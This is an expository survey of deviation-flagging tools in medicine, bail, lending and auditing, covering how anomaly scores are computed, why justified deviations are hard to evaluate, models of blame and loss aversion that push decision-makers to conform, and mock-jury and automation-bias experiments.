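# Deviation-flagging tools and conformity pressure on human decision-makers

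## What deviation-flagging tools do and when a deviation is justified

A deviation-flagging tool compares a person's decision with a *reference pattern* of how such decisions usually go and gives a signal, called a *deviation flag*, when the two differ. The reference pattern can be past decisions, a written guideline, or a model's score or recommendation. Hospitals use these tools to catch prescribing errors. Courts compare sentences with guideline ranges and bail decisions with statistical scores, and some lenders and public agencies check their staff's decisions in a similar way.

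Flags are useful because people get tired, make slips and treat similar cases differently, and a departure from usual practice is an easily detected clue that this has happened. But a flag also reaches people who deviated for a good reason. A doctor who withholds a routine drug because the patient is bleeding gets the same alert as a doctor who forgot it. If both then prescribe the drug, the tool has prevented one error and caused another.

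The first doctor's choice is a *justified deviation*, one that differs from the reference pattern and is the better decision in that case. An *override* is a decision to go ahead against a tool's alert, score or recommendation. In sentencing, a *departure* is a sentence outside the range that the guidelines recommend. *Conformity pressure* is anything that makes deviating from the pattern harder or riskier for the decision-maker without showing that the deviation is wrong. The same flag can both provide information and add pressure to conform, which makes its effects hard to interpret.

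### Four features on which the tools differ

The reference pattern matters most. It may come from colleagues' past decisions, from a guideline setting out what a committee thought they should do, or from a model. A model may supply a *risk score*, a number or level predicting an outcome such as rearrest or loan default, or a *recommendation*, which proposes an action. The two are easy to confuse, but a score of six out of ten for missing court does not settle whether to detain the defendant. A judge can "deviate" from that score only once somebody has set a cutoff.

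Tools also differ in timing. A bail score reaches the judge before the hearing, a prescribing alert appears as the doctor signs the order, and an audit report arrives weeks later. Timing matters in law, where the European Union's AI Act has a category for tools that detect deviations from prior decision-making patterns. It also matters for research, because a signal that comes before the decision leaves no record of what the person would have done without it.

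The effect of a flag also depends on who sees it. A flag shown only to the decision-maker gives them a chance to reconsider. If their supervisor sees it too, it reflects badly on their performance. If flags are published, journalists and voters can count them.

Finally, tools differ in what a user must do to proceed after a flag. Some require nothing. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) tracked alerts that went to primary care physicians' electronic inboxes without interrupting their work. A *soft stop* requires the user to dismiss the alert, usually with a click. A *reason requirement* obliges the decision-maker to record why they departed from the pattern, though a token entry can satisfy it. *Why do users override alerts?* analysed comments that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center typed in response to alerts in 2022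 and 2023, after filtering out entries such as "na" and "ok". The strictest option is a *hard stop*, which blocks the action until someone else approves it.

These features combine. A pop-up that one doctor can dismiss and a flag that needs a department head's signature may contain the same information, but they put very different amounts of pressure on the person who receives them.

### How a flag comes out of past decisions

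*Better medicine through machine learning* (Saria, Butte and Sheikh, 2018) describes the general method. Software uses historical data to build a probabilistic model of what is likely to happen in a given context, then flags any new event that is very unlikely in that context.

In *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, for example, Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010) looked for drugs that intensive care patients in Pittsburgh would normally have received but had not. They used 12,000 consecutive admissions from 2000 and 2001. On the first 6,000, they fitted a separate logistic regression, a formula that turns facts about a case into a probability, for each of 152 drugs. Each model estimated the chance that a patient would get the drug within 24 hours, based on admitting diagnosis, age, sex, intensive care unit and a severity-of-illness score.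 They used the next 3,000 admissions to discard unreliable models, which left nine. In the final 3,000, they flagged a case if the estimated chance was 0.80 or more and the patient had received neither the drug nor a clinically equivalent one. This produced 53 flags.

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, reduce the idea to one line. For a patient in state *x* and an action *y*, the anomaly score is

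Anom(*x*, *y*) = 1 − P(*y* | *x*),

where P(*y* | *x*) is the estimated probability of that action in that state. Leaving out a drug that 85% of similar patients receive scores 0.85. Their system computes the score against the patient's state before the action and again against the state at the next daily reading, keeps the lower of the two, and raises an alert if it passes a threshold. An order that looked odd yesterday but makes sense in light of this morning's results therefore raises no alert.

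Nothing in the formula refers to whether the patient gets better. It measures rarity, and rare does not mean wrong. At a threshold of 0.80, a well-calibrated model will flag omissions that up to one comparable patient in five had also experienced, presumably not always by mistake. Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier analysis for accelerating clinical discovery*, sort the causes of outliers into four groups:

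- errors, such as an extra digit in a patient's recorded weight;
- faults in the underlying system, such as disease or fraud;
- natural deviations, such as a very tall but healthy person;
- novelties, which arise from a mechanism that the model of normal behaviour leaves out.

The probability is low in every group, and it takes someone who knows the field to tell them apart.

How unusual a decision is gives some indication of whether it is an error. Hauskrecht and colleagues asked 15 physicians to assess 222 alerts, with three reviewing each alert, and a majority found the alert useful in 55% of cases. That share rose from 25% for the weakest outliers to 66% for the strongest, so even among the strongest, about a third of alerts did not persuade most of their reviewers. The study used old records and no treating doctor saw an alert, so the figures are evidence of how well flags pick out errors,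 but not of how doctors would have responded to them.

A score trained on outcomes might estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court if released, whereas a model trained on past decisions estimates the chance that a judge would release the defendant. The second kind of model reflects whatever influenced those decisions. Saria and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model trained on past hospital admissions, which depend partly on free beds and the patient's insurance. If used for triage, it could wrongly class a sick person as not needing admission. They warn that such models can also replicate past biases around race and sex. If a whole ward overuses a sedative, a tool built from its records will flag a doctor who prescribes less of it.

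Developers have partly moved to a third approach, training models on examples of known errors. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies and finds that work before 2021 relied almost exclusively on spotting anomalies, and that models trained on labelled errors spread afterwards. The labels are imperfect. One team trained its model to predict which orders staff would later void, but estimated that only about 70% of voided orders were true medication errors.

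### The broken leg

The standard example of a justified deviation comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction, even if the formula is excellent, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

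One of the Pittsburgh alerts was such a case. A patient who had undergone heart surgery two days earlier would normally have been on heparin, which prevents blood clots, and the system recommended continuing it. But the patient was bleeding persistently and had gone back into surgery. Staff had recorded this only in the written progress notes, which the system could not use. *Soft information*, meaning relevant knowledge that a tool lacks, is the main reason a deviation can be right even when the model has made no mistake with the data it had.

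Meehl's broken-leg example is persuasive because anyone can check a fracture, and its effect on plans for an evening out is obvious. A loan officer's impression of an applicant and a judge's reading of a defendant's manner are much less reliable. Meehl himself held that clinicians should only rarely set a good formula aside. Someone therefore has to decide which claimed exceptions are real, and there are three standards for doing so.

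The most natural standard for judging a deviation is its outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or the defendant came back to court. Because a sound decision can end badly, this standard works better for groups of cases than for individual ones. Experts can review a single case, but they disagree. In the Pittsburgh study, pairs of physicians reviewing the same alerts agreed on their usefulness 59% to 80% of the time. After correction for chance, their agreement was between 0.18 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Under the legal standard, a deviation is justified if the rules allowed it and the decision-maker gave a reason that the rules accept. These three standards can conflict. For example, a judge may release a defendant on proper legal grounds and with every colleague's approval, and the defendant may still abscond.

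### Why deviations are hard to grade

Judging decisions by their outcomes is difficult because outcomes are visible only for some decisions, and the people under study determine which. For example, when a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that defendant would have missed court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name.

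D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a consultant on small loans. When loan officers approved an application that the model would have refused, repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted. But if the officers refused an application that the model would have approved, no loan was made, so there was no outcome to check.

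When a deviation flag changes a decision, the outcome needed to evaluate the change may be missing. Suppose loan officers usually refuse a certain class of applicant. If an officer deviates and lends, anyone can later check whether the applicant repaid. But if the officer sees a flag and refuses after all, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Comparing the applicant with similar people who did get loans may not solve this, because the officer may have been acting on soft information that the data do not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this case formally. When a judge sees more than the algorithm does, the paper's method gives a range for the quantities of interest. To get a single figure, it has to assume, among other things, that outcomes are missing at random once the recorded facts are accounted for.

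The range can be wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, work out how far hidden outcomes limit a comparison between human decisions and those of a model that never acted. In D'Amour's restatement of the simplest case, the width of the range is

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officer refuses, model approves),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to that of lending to a bad one. If such disagreements make up 10% of all applications and the two errors cost the same, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a band 20 percentage points wide.

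Randomization avoids much of this problem when the question is whether people decide better with a tool than without it. If chance determines which applications come with the tool's advice, the groups with and without advice should contain the same share of people who would repay. So if the share of applicants who get loans and repay them is 3 percentage points lower in one group, the share who would have repaid but were refused must be 3 points higher in that group, even though no one can identify those people individually. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors from observed outcomes alone, provided that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how the officer reached it.

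### An invented example

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 decisions deviate from the usual pattern. Of those 50, 20 are justified and 30 are not, though nobody would know this in practice. A tool flags all 50. The decision-makers back down in 18 of the 30 unjustified cases and in 8 of the 20 justified ones.

| | Before the flags | After the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 50 | 24 |
| Unjustified deviations | 30 | 12 |
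| Justified deviations | 20 | 12 |
| Good deviations abandoned | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions among the 50 cases | 30 | 20 |

An agency that counts deviations sees 26 fewer of them, a fall of more than half. Of those 26 reversals, 18 corrected errors and 8 created them, so there were ten fewer errors overall. The agency can't tell from its count whether errors rose or fell. The count would have dropped by the same 26 if every reversal had been of an unjustified deviation, which would have meant 26 fewer errors, or if the reversals had included all 20 justified deviations and six unjustified ones, which would have meant 14 more.

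The errors may also differ in severity. With these numbers, the tool does more harm than good if the average harm from losing a justified deviation is more than 2.25 times the average harm prevented by correcting an unjustified one.

The other 950 decisions follow the pattern and are not flagged, though some may be wrong, including broken-leg cases that nobody noticed. In the studies of anomaly-based tools that Hêche and colleagues reviewed, often more than 75% of alerts were correct, but the studies did not systematically measure what share of all errors the tools found.

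### How directly a study bears on the question

A direct test would show people a flag computed from past decisions while they can still change their minds, and record how often they give up good and bad deviations. Few studies do this, and most of the evidence comes from related tools, which can be ranked by how closely they resemble a flag of this kind.

| Directness | What the decision-maker gets | Difference from the direct case |
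|---|---|---|
| Flag based on past decisions | Notice that the decision is unusual for similar cases | None |
| Flag based on a guideline | Notice that the decision falls outside a written rule or range | The pattern is somebody's considered advice, sometimes with legal force |
| Recommendation | A proposed action, often before any decision | No separate signal marks the disagreement |
| Score alone | A prediction | The person must work out which action would agree with it |

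The ranking reflects how closely each tool resembles a true deviation flag, not the quality of the evidence. A good randomized trial of a score can be far more reliable than a handful of interviews about a true flag. Results from the lower rows can also understate or overstate the pressure a flag creates. A bare score may understate it because nothing on the screen marks the person's disagreement, and a guideline may overstate it where an appeal court can enforce the range.

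## Why a flag can change a decision without adding information

Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that releasing a defendant is the right decision, and a flag appears because judges usually detain in similar cases. If the judge then detains, the flag may have changed their opinion of the defendant. Or the judge may still think release is 60% likely to be right, but detain because the flag gives them more to lose by releasing the defendant. The court's records would be the same in both cases.

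A flag can act on a decision through four channels:

- information: the flag points to something about the case, such as an overlooked test result, and the person revises their view;
- blame: an error costs the person more if they made it while deviating, or less if they made it while conforming;
- effort: deviating means typing a reason, phoning a supervisor or waiting for approval;
- reference point: the person comes to see the usual decision as the default, and feels a bad result as a loss compared with it, even if nobody else finds out.

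Only the information channel depends on the flag being good evidence. Blame, effort and the reference point are forms of conformity pressure, and they influence the decision just as strongly when the flag is wrong.

### A threshold for deviating

A little algebra shows how the channels combine. Assume that the person can either follow the pattern or deviate from it, and that one of the two is right. Let q be their belief, after seeing the flag, that deviating is right. An error costs them c_D if they deviated and c_C if they conformed, and deviating takes effort worth k whatever the result. The expected cost of deviating is then (1 − q)c_D + k, and the expected cost of conforming is q × c_C. The person deviates only if the cost of deviating is lower, which means

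q > (c_D + k) / (c_D + c_C).

If deviating takes no extra effort and an error is equally bad whether the judge deviates or not, the threshold is 0.5, and the judge in the example releases the defendant. If an error made while deviating is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75, and the same judge with the same opinion detains. The judge now forgoes every deviation they believe is 50 to 75% likely to be right. If those beliefs are accurate and spread evenly over the range, about 62.5% of the forgone deviations would have been right.

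Without effort costs, the threshold depends only on the ratio of c_D to c_C. Cutting the cost of a conforming error to a third raises the threshold to 0.75, as does tripling the cost of a deviating one. So an agency can create strong pressure to conform without criticizing anyone for deviating, by promising to stand behind staff who followed the tool.

Effort has a different effect, which shrinks as the decision becomes more serious. If both errors carry a loss of c, the threshold is 0.5 + k/2c. When k is a fifth of c, the threshold is 0.6, but for a decision ten times as serious it is only 0.51. A tedious form should therefore deter deviations mainly in minor cases. But once k is as large as c_C, the threshold reaches 1 and the person conforms even when certain that conforming is wrong. Blame for errors can't do that by itself, because someone who is certain of being right doesn't expect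 to make an error.

Information changes only q, but a flag can change both q and the threshold. For example, a flag might lower a judge's belief in release from 0.8 to 0.7 and raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. Together these changes reverse the decision, though neither would have done so alone.

### The bail judge who wants cover

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, modelled the blame channel for bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there set bail by phone after a court employee described the case and, in many calls, gave the defendant's risk level as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money for release if the level was low or moderate, but the risk levels were still calculated the same way.

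In the model, a judge chooses between money bail and lenient bail, and cares only about damage to their reputation. Lenient bail costs the judge something if the defendant misses court or is rearrested, because the decision then looks like a mistake. Money bail costs something if the defendant stays in jail. If a defendant pays, gets out and then misbehaves, the judge pays no price, since harshness looks justified. The judge therefore sets money bail when

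Pr(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > Pr(detention) × cost of detention,

where the left side applies to lenient bail and the right side to money bail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that money bail leads to detention half the time and that the judge minds a lenient decision that goes wrong five times as much as a detention. The judge will then require money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%.

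Albright compares two theories of what the new recommendation did. If recommendations matter only because they convey predictions, this one should have changed nothing, because judges already knew the risk levels it was based on. The other theory is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it, in this case the state legislature. Misconduct after lenient bail then does the judge less harm. If sharing the blame halves that harm, the cutoff in the example rises from 10% to 20%, and defendants between those levels no longer have to pay. Lenient bail should then become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

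Lenient bail became more common, by 30 to 40% in marginal cases on Albright's estimate, which counts against the prediction-only theory. It is weaker evidence that blame in particular was the reason. Before the law, the phone call could leave out the risk level, so the predictions were partly new to some judges. Judges may also have read the recommendation as the legislature's view of how much risk is acceptable, and agreed with it or felt bound by it. Albright has also described the effect more broadly, as working "through preferences as well as predictions". The effort of overriding the recommendation is an unlikely explanation, because a judge only had to say a few words to the court employee, such as "flight risk".

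Albright offers anecdotes about blame itself. Judges in New York City used the law as cover for conforming to it, telling courtrooms that they were releasing people only because it forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail deviated from the man's risk assessment.

### When a recommendation becomes the default

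*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the more general theory. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as detaining, and a risky one, such as releasing. The person and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. The person wants the same results as the tool's designer, except that an error carries an extra penalty for them if they made it against the recommendation. With this penalty included in c_D and effort set to zero, the person's decision rule is the threshold above. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for every deviation, right or wrong, which corresponds to k.

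They trace the extra penalty to two sources, the first of which is institutional. A doctor whose patient comes to harm may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the pre-employment test favoured the candidate. These penalties are lopsided because an unnecessary test or a needless detention rarely causes an outcry. Pressure should therefore be strongest when the tool recommends the safe option and the person wants to take the risk.

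The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people compare their result with what they would have got by following the recommendation. By that comparison, only someone who deviates and is wrong can lose, and the loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. If both errors are otherwise equally bad, the threshold becomes λ/(λ + 1), or 0.67 when losses count double and 0.75 when they count triple. Loss aversion can thus produce the same decisions as fear of a supervisor.

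One of their examples shows the size of the effect. A judge and an algorithm each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will misbehave if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its own number is above 0.5. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge without the tool is wrong in 25% of cases, and a judge who treats the recommendation purely as information is wrong in 12.5%. If the judge is penalized three times as heavily for an error made by releasing against advice, releases against advice fall by half. Of the releases the judge gives up, 62.5% would have been correct. The overall error rate rises to 14.1%, so the tool is still well worth having but loses part of its benefit. If the extra penalties become enormous for errors made by either releasing or detaining against advice, the judge copies the algorithm, and the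 error rate returns to 25%.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings the result is worse than having no tool at all. They propose giving fewer of the recommendations that people are afraid to reject, and making no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. For a deviation flag, the equivalent would be to leave weak outliers unflagged. Hauskrecht and colleagues also found alerts least useful for these cases.

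### Past decisions and reputation

In both models, the recommendations come from predictions of outcomes. When the reference pattern is made of colleagues' decisions, the closest theory is about herding and doesn't involve a tool. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers who worry about their standing in the job market may rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information, even though this is bad for society.

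In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers make decisions in turn. Each is either smart and receives useful information, or dumb and receives only noise, and neither knows which type they are. The market then judges their ability by their choices and the results. Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart managers to make correlated errors. If smart managers tend to be wrong together, a manager who contradicts a colleague gives the market a reason to think that he or she is not smart.

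Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that herding needs no such correlation. Suppose an investment starts with a 55% chance of success, and each manager's private signal is right 60% of the time. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels out the first and leaves the chance of success at 55%. A manager looks smart by appearing to have received the signal that events later confirm, so the second manager invests too. Nobody can tell from this choice that the second signal was bad.

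Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish this from statistical herding, in which people follow earlier decisions because those decisions are evidence. People may have good reason to follow a flag computed from past decisions on the same grounds. But if the earlier decision-makers were copying one another, a thousand matching decisions may contain little more information than the first few. The flag could make this worse, because each deviation it deters enters the records as one more conforming decision. A model retrained on those records will then rate the remaining deviations as even more unusual.

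Concern for reputation can also make people deviate too often. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) models judges who know how able they are and want others to think them able. Good judges have accurate information of their own and so depend less on past decisions. Contradicting those decisions therefore looks like a sign of ability, and judges do it too often. The risk of being reversed on appeal restrains the weaker ones. Levy finds that judges decide more efficiently when evaluators can discover an error only through an appeal, because contradicting past decisions makes an appeal more likely. A flag that sends unusual rulings to a reviewer might have a similar restraining effect, which would help where judges deviate too often.

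The direction of the pressure depends on what the people watching admire. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, ran an online experiment in which being watched made people follow a tool less. The 220 participants sorted blurred images into 16 categories. They answered first, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it, which is close to how a deviation flag works. Everyone ended with a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average. That group switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Their only audience was a stranger whose opinion could not affect their pay. A hospital or court where colleagues expect people to follow the tool could well produce the opposite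 result.

### When deterrence improves decisions

The calculation that most lost deviations would have been right assumed accurate beliefs. Many people are overconfident, and for them a higher threshold can be an improvement. Let r be the share of deterred deviations that really would have been right. Let h_D be the harm that a wrong deviation does to the people affected, and h_C the harm of wrongly conforming. Deterrence helps if

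r < h_D / (h_D + h_C).

When the two harms are equal, the flag helps if fewer than half of the deterred deviations were right. In the earlier example of 50 flagged decisions, the share was 31%.

Deterring deviations reduces errors only if people are fairly overconfident. Suppose again that the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and that beliefs are spread evenly between the two. The average belief among the deterred deviations is 62.5%, so people must overstate their chances by more than 12.5 percentage points before deterrence helps. If they overstate them by 20 points, only 42.5% of the deterred deviations would have been right, and deterring 100 of them results in 15 fewer errors. The best threshold for these people is 0.7, where their deviations are right half the time. If they overstate their chances by only 10 points, 52.5% would have been right, and the pressure does slight harm. It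 does more harm when people are underconfident, because they already deviate too rarely.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of judges in a US city's bail courts did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Deterring overrides would probably have improved most of those judges' decisions. But the same pressure would also have fallen on the few judges whose overrides beat the algorithm and were worth keeping.

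Overconfidence is also distinct from low ability. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that had 732 participants, according to INFORMS in *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*. Among people of equal ability, those with accurate beliefs about their own ability benefited more from AI help. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found the same pattern among professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Neither study pressured people to conform, but both suggest an alternative to such pressure. Helping people see how often they are right would remove bad deviations without discouraging good ones.

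The display can affect these beliefs. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. Where this made their self-assessment less accurate, they accepted fewer of the AI's correct predictions and made more errors. The same shift could be an improvement for people who started out overconfident.

Deterrence can help for a second reason, even when beliefs are accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the decision-maker's incentives differ from those of the tool's designer, pressure to follow the tool may bring decisions closer to what the designer wants. A bail judge who gets blamed for crimes by released defendants, but never for needless detentions, will detain too many people. A recommendation to release offsets that bias by protecting the judge from blame, whereas a recommendation to detain would add to it.

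### Telling the channels apart

Each channel should leave different traces in the data.

| Channel | What it changes | When the flag should have more effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information | q | The person did not already know what the flag conveys, and the tool is accurate |
| Blame | c_D or c_C | Others can see the flag, or public scrutiny is high |
| Effort | k | Deviating takes longer, staff are busy, and the case is minor |
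| Reference point | The weight on losses from deviating | The display presents one option as the default, even in private |

Checking whether the abandoned deviations were right or wrong is not enough to show whether a flag worked through information or blame. An informative flag should mostly remove wrong deviations, but blame alone will do the same if decision-makers are overconfident enough. A better test holds one of these fixed while the other changes. Albright's study does this by following judges who mostly knew the risk levels before the recommendation arrived. Mock-jury experiments instead measure how much blame people assign.

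Elections offer a useful test because they change how closely judges are scrutinized without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards their decisions returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little. This fits the blame channel well, since judges are unlikely to have learned something from the algorithm before the election and forgotten it afterwards. But an election also makes any release that goes wrong more damaging for the judge, so some of the extra detention may have been general caution unrelated to the recommendation.

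The reference point is the hardest channel to isolate, because loss aversion and blame lead to the same choices. To separate them, a researcher has to remove the audience or ask people how they feel. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) took the second approach and found that going against a norm increased regret. Regret did not differ significantly between norms set by colleagues and norms set by superiors, although one would expect a difference if people mainly feared their boss. But the norms in that experiment concerned whether to use AI advice, and greater regret does not establish that people would change their decisions. Experiments on actual choices are needed to test whether a private notice that "colleagues usually decide otherwise" would make a professional give up a sound decision.

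## Laboratory and mock-jury experiments on departing from a machine's advice

The blame channel depends on other people judging an error more harshly when the decision-maker went against a tool's advice. Mock-jury experiments test this by giving participants versions of a story about a harmful mistake that differ in one detail. Other laboratory experiments study the decision-makers, often by giving them advice that the researcher knows is wrong. Researchers assign the versions at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the change they made. When they know the right answer in advance, they can also grade every override, which a court or a bank can't do.

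Participants in these experiments used the tool for a single session and had no career to protect. Most were students or members of the public, and most saw a recommendation or a bare score rather than a flag based on past decisions.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrides AI

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have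 made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 members of the German public. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

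A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give standard care also departs from standard care, so the fairest comparison keeps the treatment the same and changes only the AI's advice.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
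| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip.)

In a 2020 experiment, contradicting the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, and giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had advised. Participants behaved as if they were adding two separate penalties. They do not seem to have split into one group that cared only about the AI and another that cared only about standard care, because ratings should then have clustered at two levels when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, and they did not.

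By 2023 the American penalty for contradicting the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the wording of the question had changed too, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. When the AI gave nonstandard advice, participants in 2020 rated a doctor who accepted it slightly higher than one who rejected it, while in 2023 the two ratings were statistically equivalent. In both studies, a doctor who gets standard advice is safer following it.

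This matters for a flag computed from past decisions, because such a flag nearly always favours common practice. A doctor who ignores it departs from both common practice and the machine's advice. That case is in the bottom row of the table, which has the lowest rating in all three columns. But every version of the story included an AI recommendation, so the ratings don't measure how much worse the departure looked than it would have without one.

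The German physicians were more lenient overall. They rated a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice only 0.24 points below one who gave it with the AI's support, a difference that could be due to chance. For the nonstandard dose, the gap was about 0.76 points and statistically significant. The German public showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard dose. The size of the penalty evidently depends on who is judging, though the physicians came from four academic hospitals and may not be typical court experts.

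### Auditors, radiologists and the reliability of the tool

Long before modern AI, auditing firms adopted decision aids partly to have a standard they could defend in court. In *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) pointed out that the same standard could have legal consequences for auditors who did not follow it.

Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) tested this on mock jurors and included the comparison missing from the cancer experiments, an auditor who had not used the aid. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible for a failed audit than one who never used it. They held an auditor who followed its recommendation less responsible, even though the recommendation was wrong. In terms of the earlier threshold, the aid increased the penalty for an error made by deviating and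 reduced the penalty for one made by conforming. When the aid was unreliable, using it had almost no effect on blame.

Robert Rufus found otherwise for tax preparers. In *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, 226 people qualified for jury service judged a hypothetical negligence suit, and the preparer's use of a decision aid affected their view of liability whether or not the aid was reliable. The disagreement matters because people have little legal reason to follow a bad tool unless jurors ignore its reliability.

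In a more recent mock-jury experiment led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein warned that the radiologist's legal position could then be worse than if no AI had been used. Penn State's account of the work adds that jurors were less inclined to find liability when they learned the AI's error rates.

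That last result bears on whether the extra blame is unfair. In the cancer and radiology stories, whoever overrode the AI had rejected advice that turned out to be right. Jurors may have treated this as evidence of carelessness, and it is some evidence. Jurors who learn that the AI often raises false alarms can more easily see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a correct warning. So part of the penalty may reflect a reasonable inference about the radiologist's care rather than a dislike of people who defy machines.

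People deciding whether to override a tool face pressure to follow it whether or not it is right. They don't yet know if it is, and they can expect a mistake to look worse if the tool had warned them. A justified deviation that ends well brings no lawsuit, so no jury credits them for it.

Even if jurors blame doctors more for overriding advice than for following it, following it isn't always the legally safer choice. Tobia and colleagues note that the risk of liability depends on how likely harm is, as well as on how a jury would judge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jurors would find against 60% of doctors who did harm by overriding and 40% of those who did harm by following advice. If exactly one of the two choices would cause harm, a doctor who wanted only to avoid liability would override when the chance of harm from following the advice was above 60%.

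Real trials may produce different gaps. Jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case, and many claims settle before a jury sees them. There are few real verdicts to compare with the experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, relays a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may be a factor.

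### Following advice against better evidence

People also follow wrong advice when no jury is involved. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

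The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. They showed *automation bias*, which means using an automated cue as a substitute for checking the evidence. They did so despite underestimating the aid's accuracy, since on average they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

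The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. It had about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the aid was wrong or gave no alert. A manager looking only at the total would not have seen these added errors.

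The experiment can't show exactly why students obeyed the aid. A busy student may not have looked at the gauge, or may have seen it and trusted the aid more. In neither case would the student be responding to blame. A clearer display might help a student who never looked, but not one who saw the gauge and discounted it.

One possible remedy is to hold people accountable for accuracy. This should give them more reason to avoid both kinds of error, without favouring the tool, and so make checking more worthwhile. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

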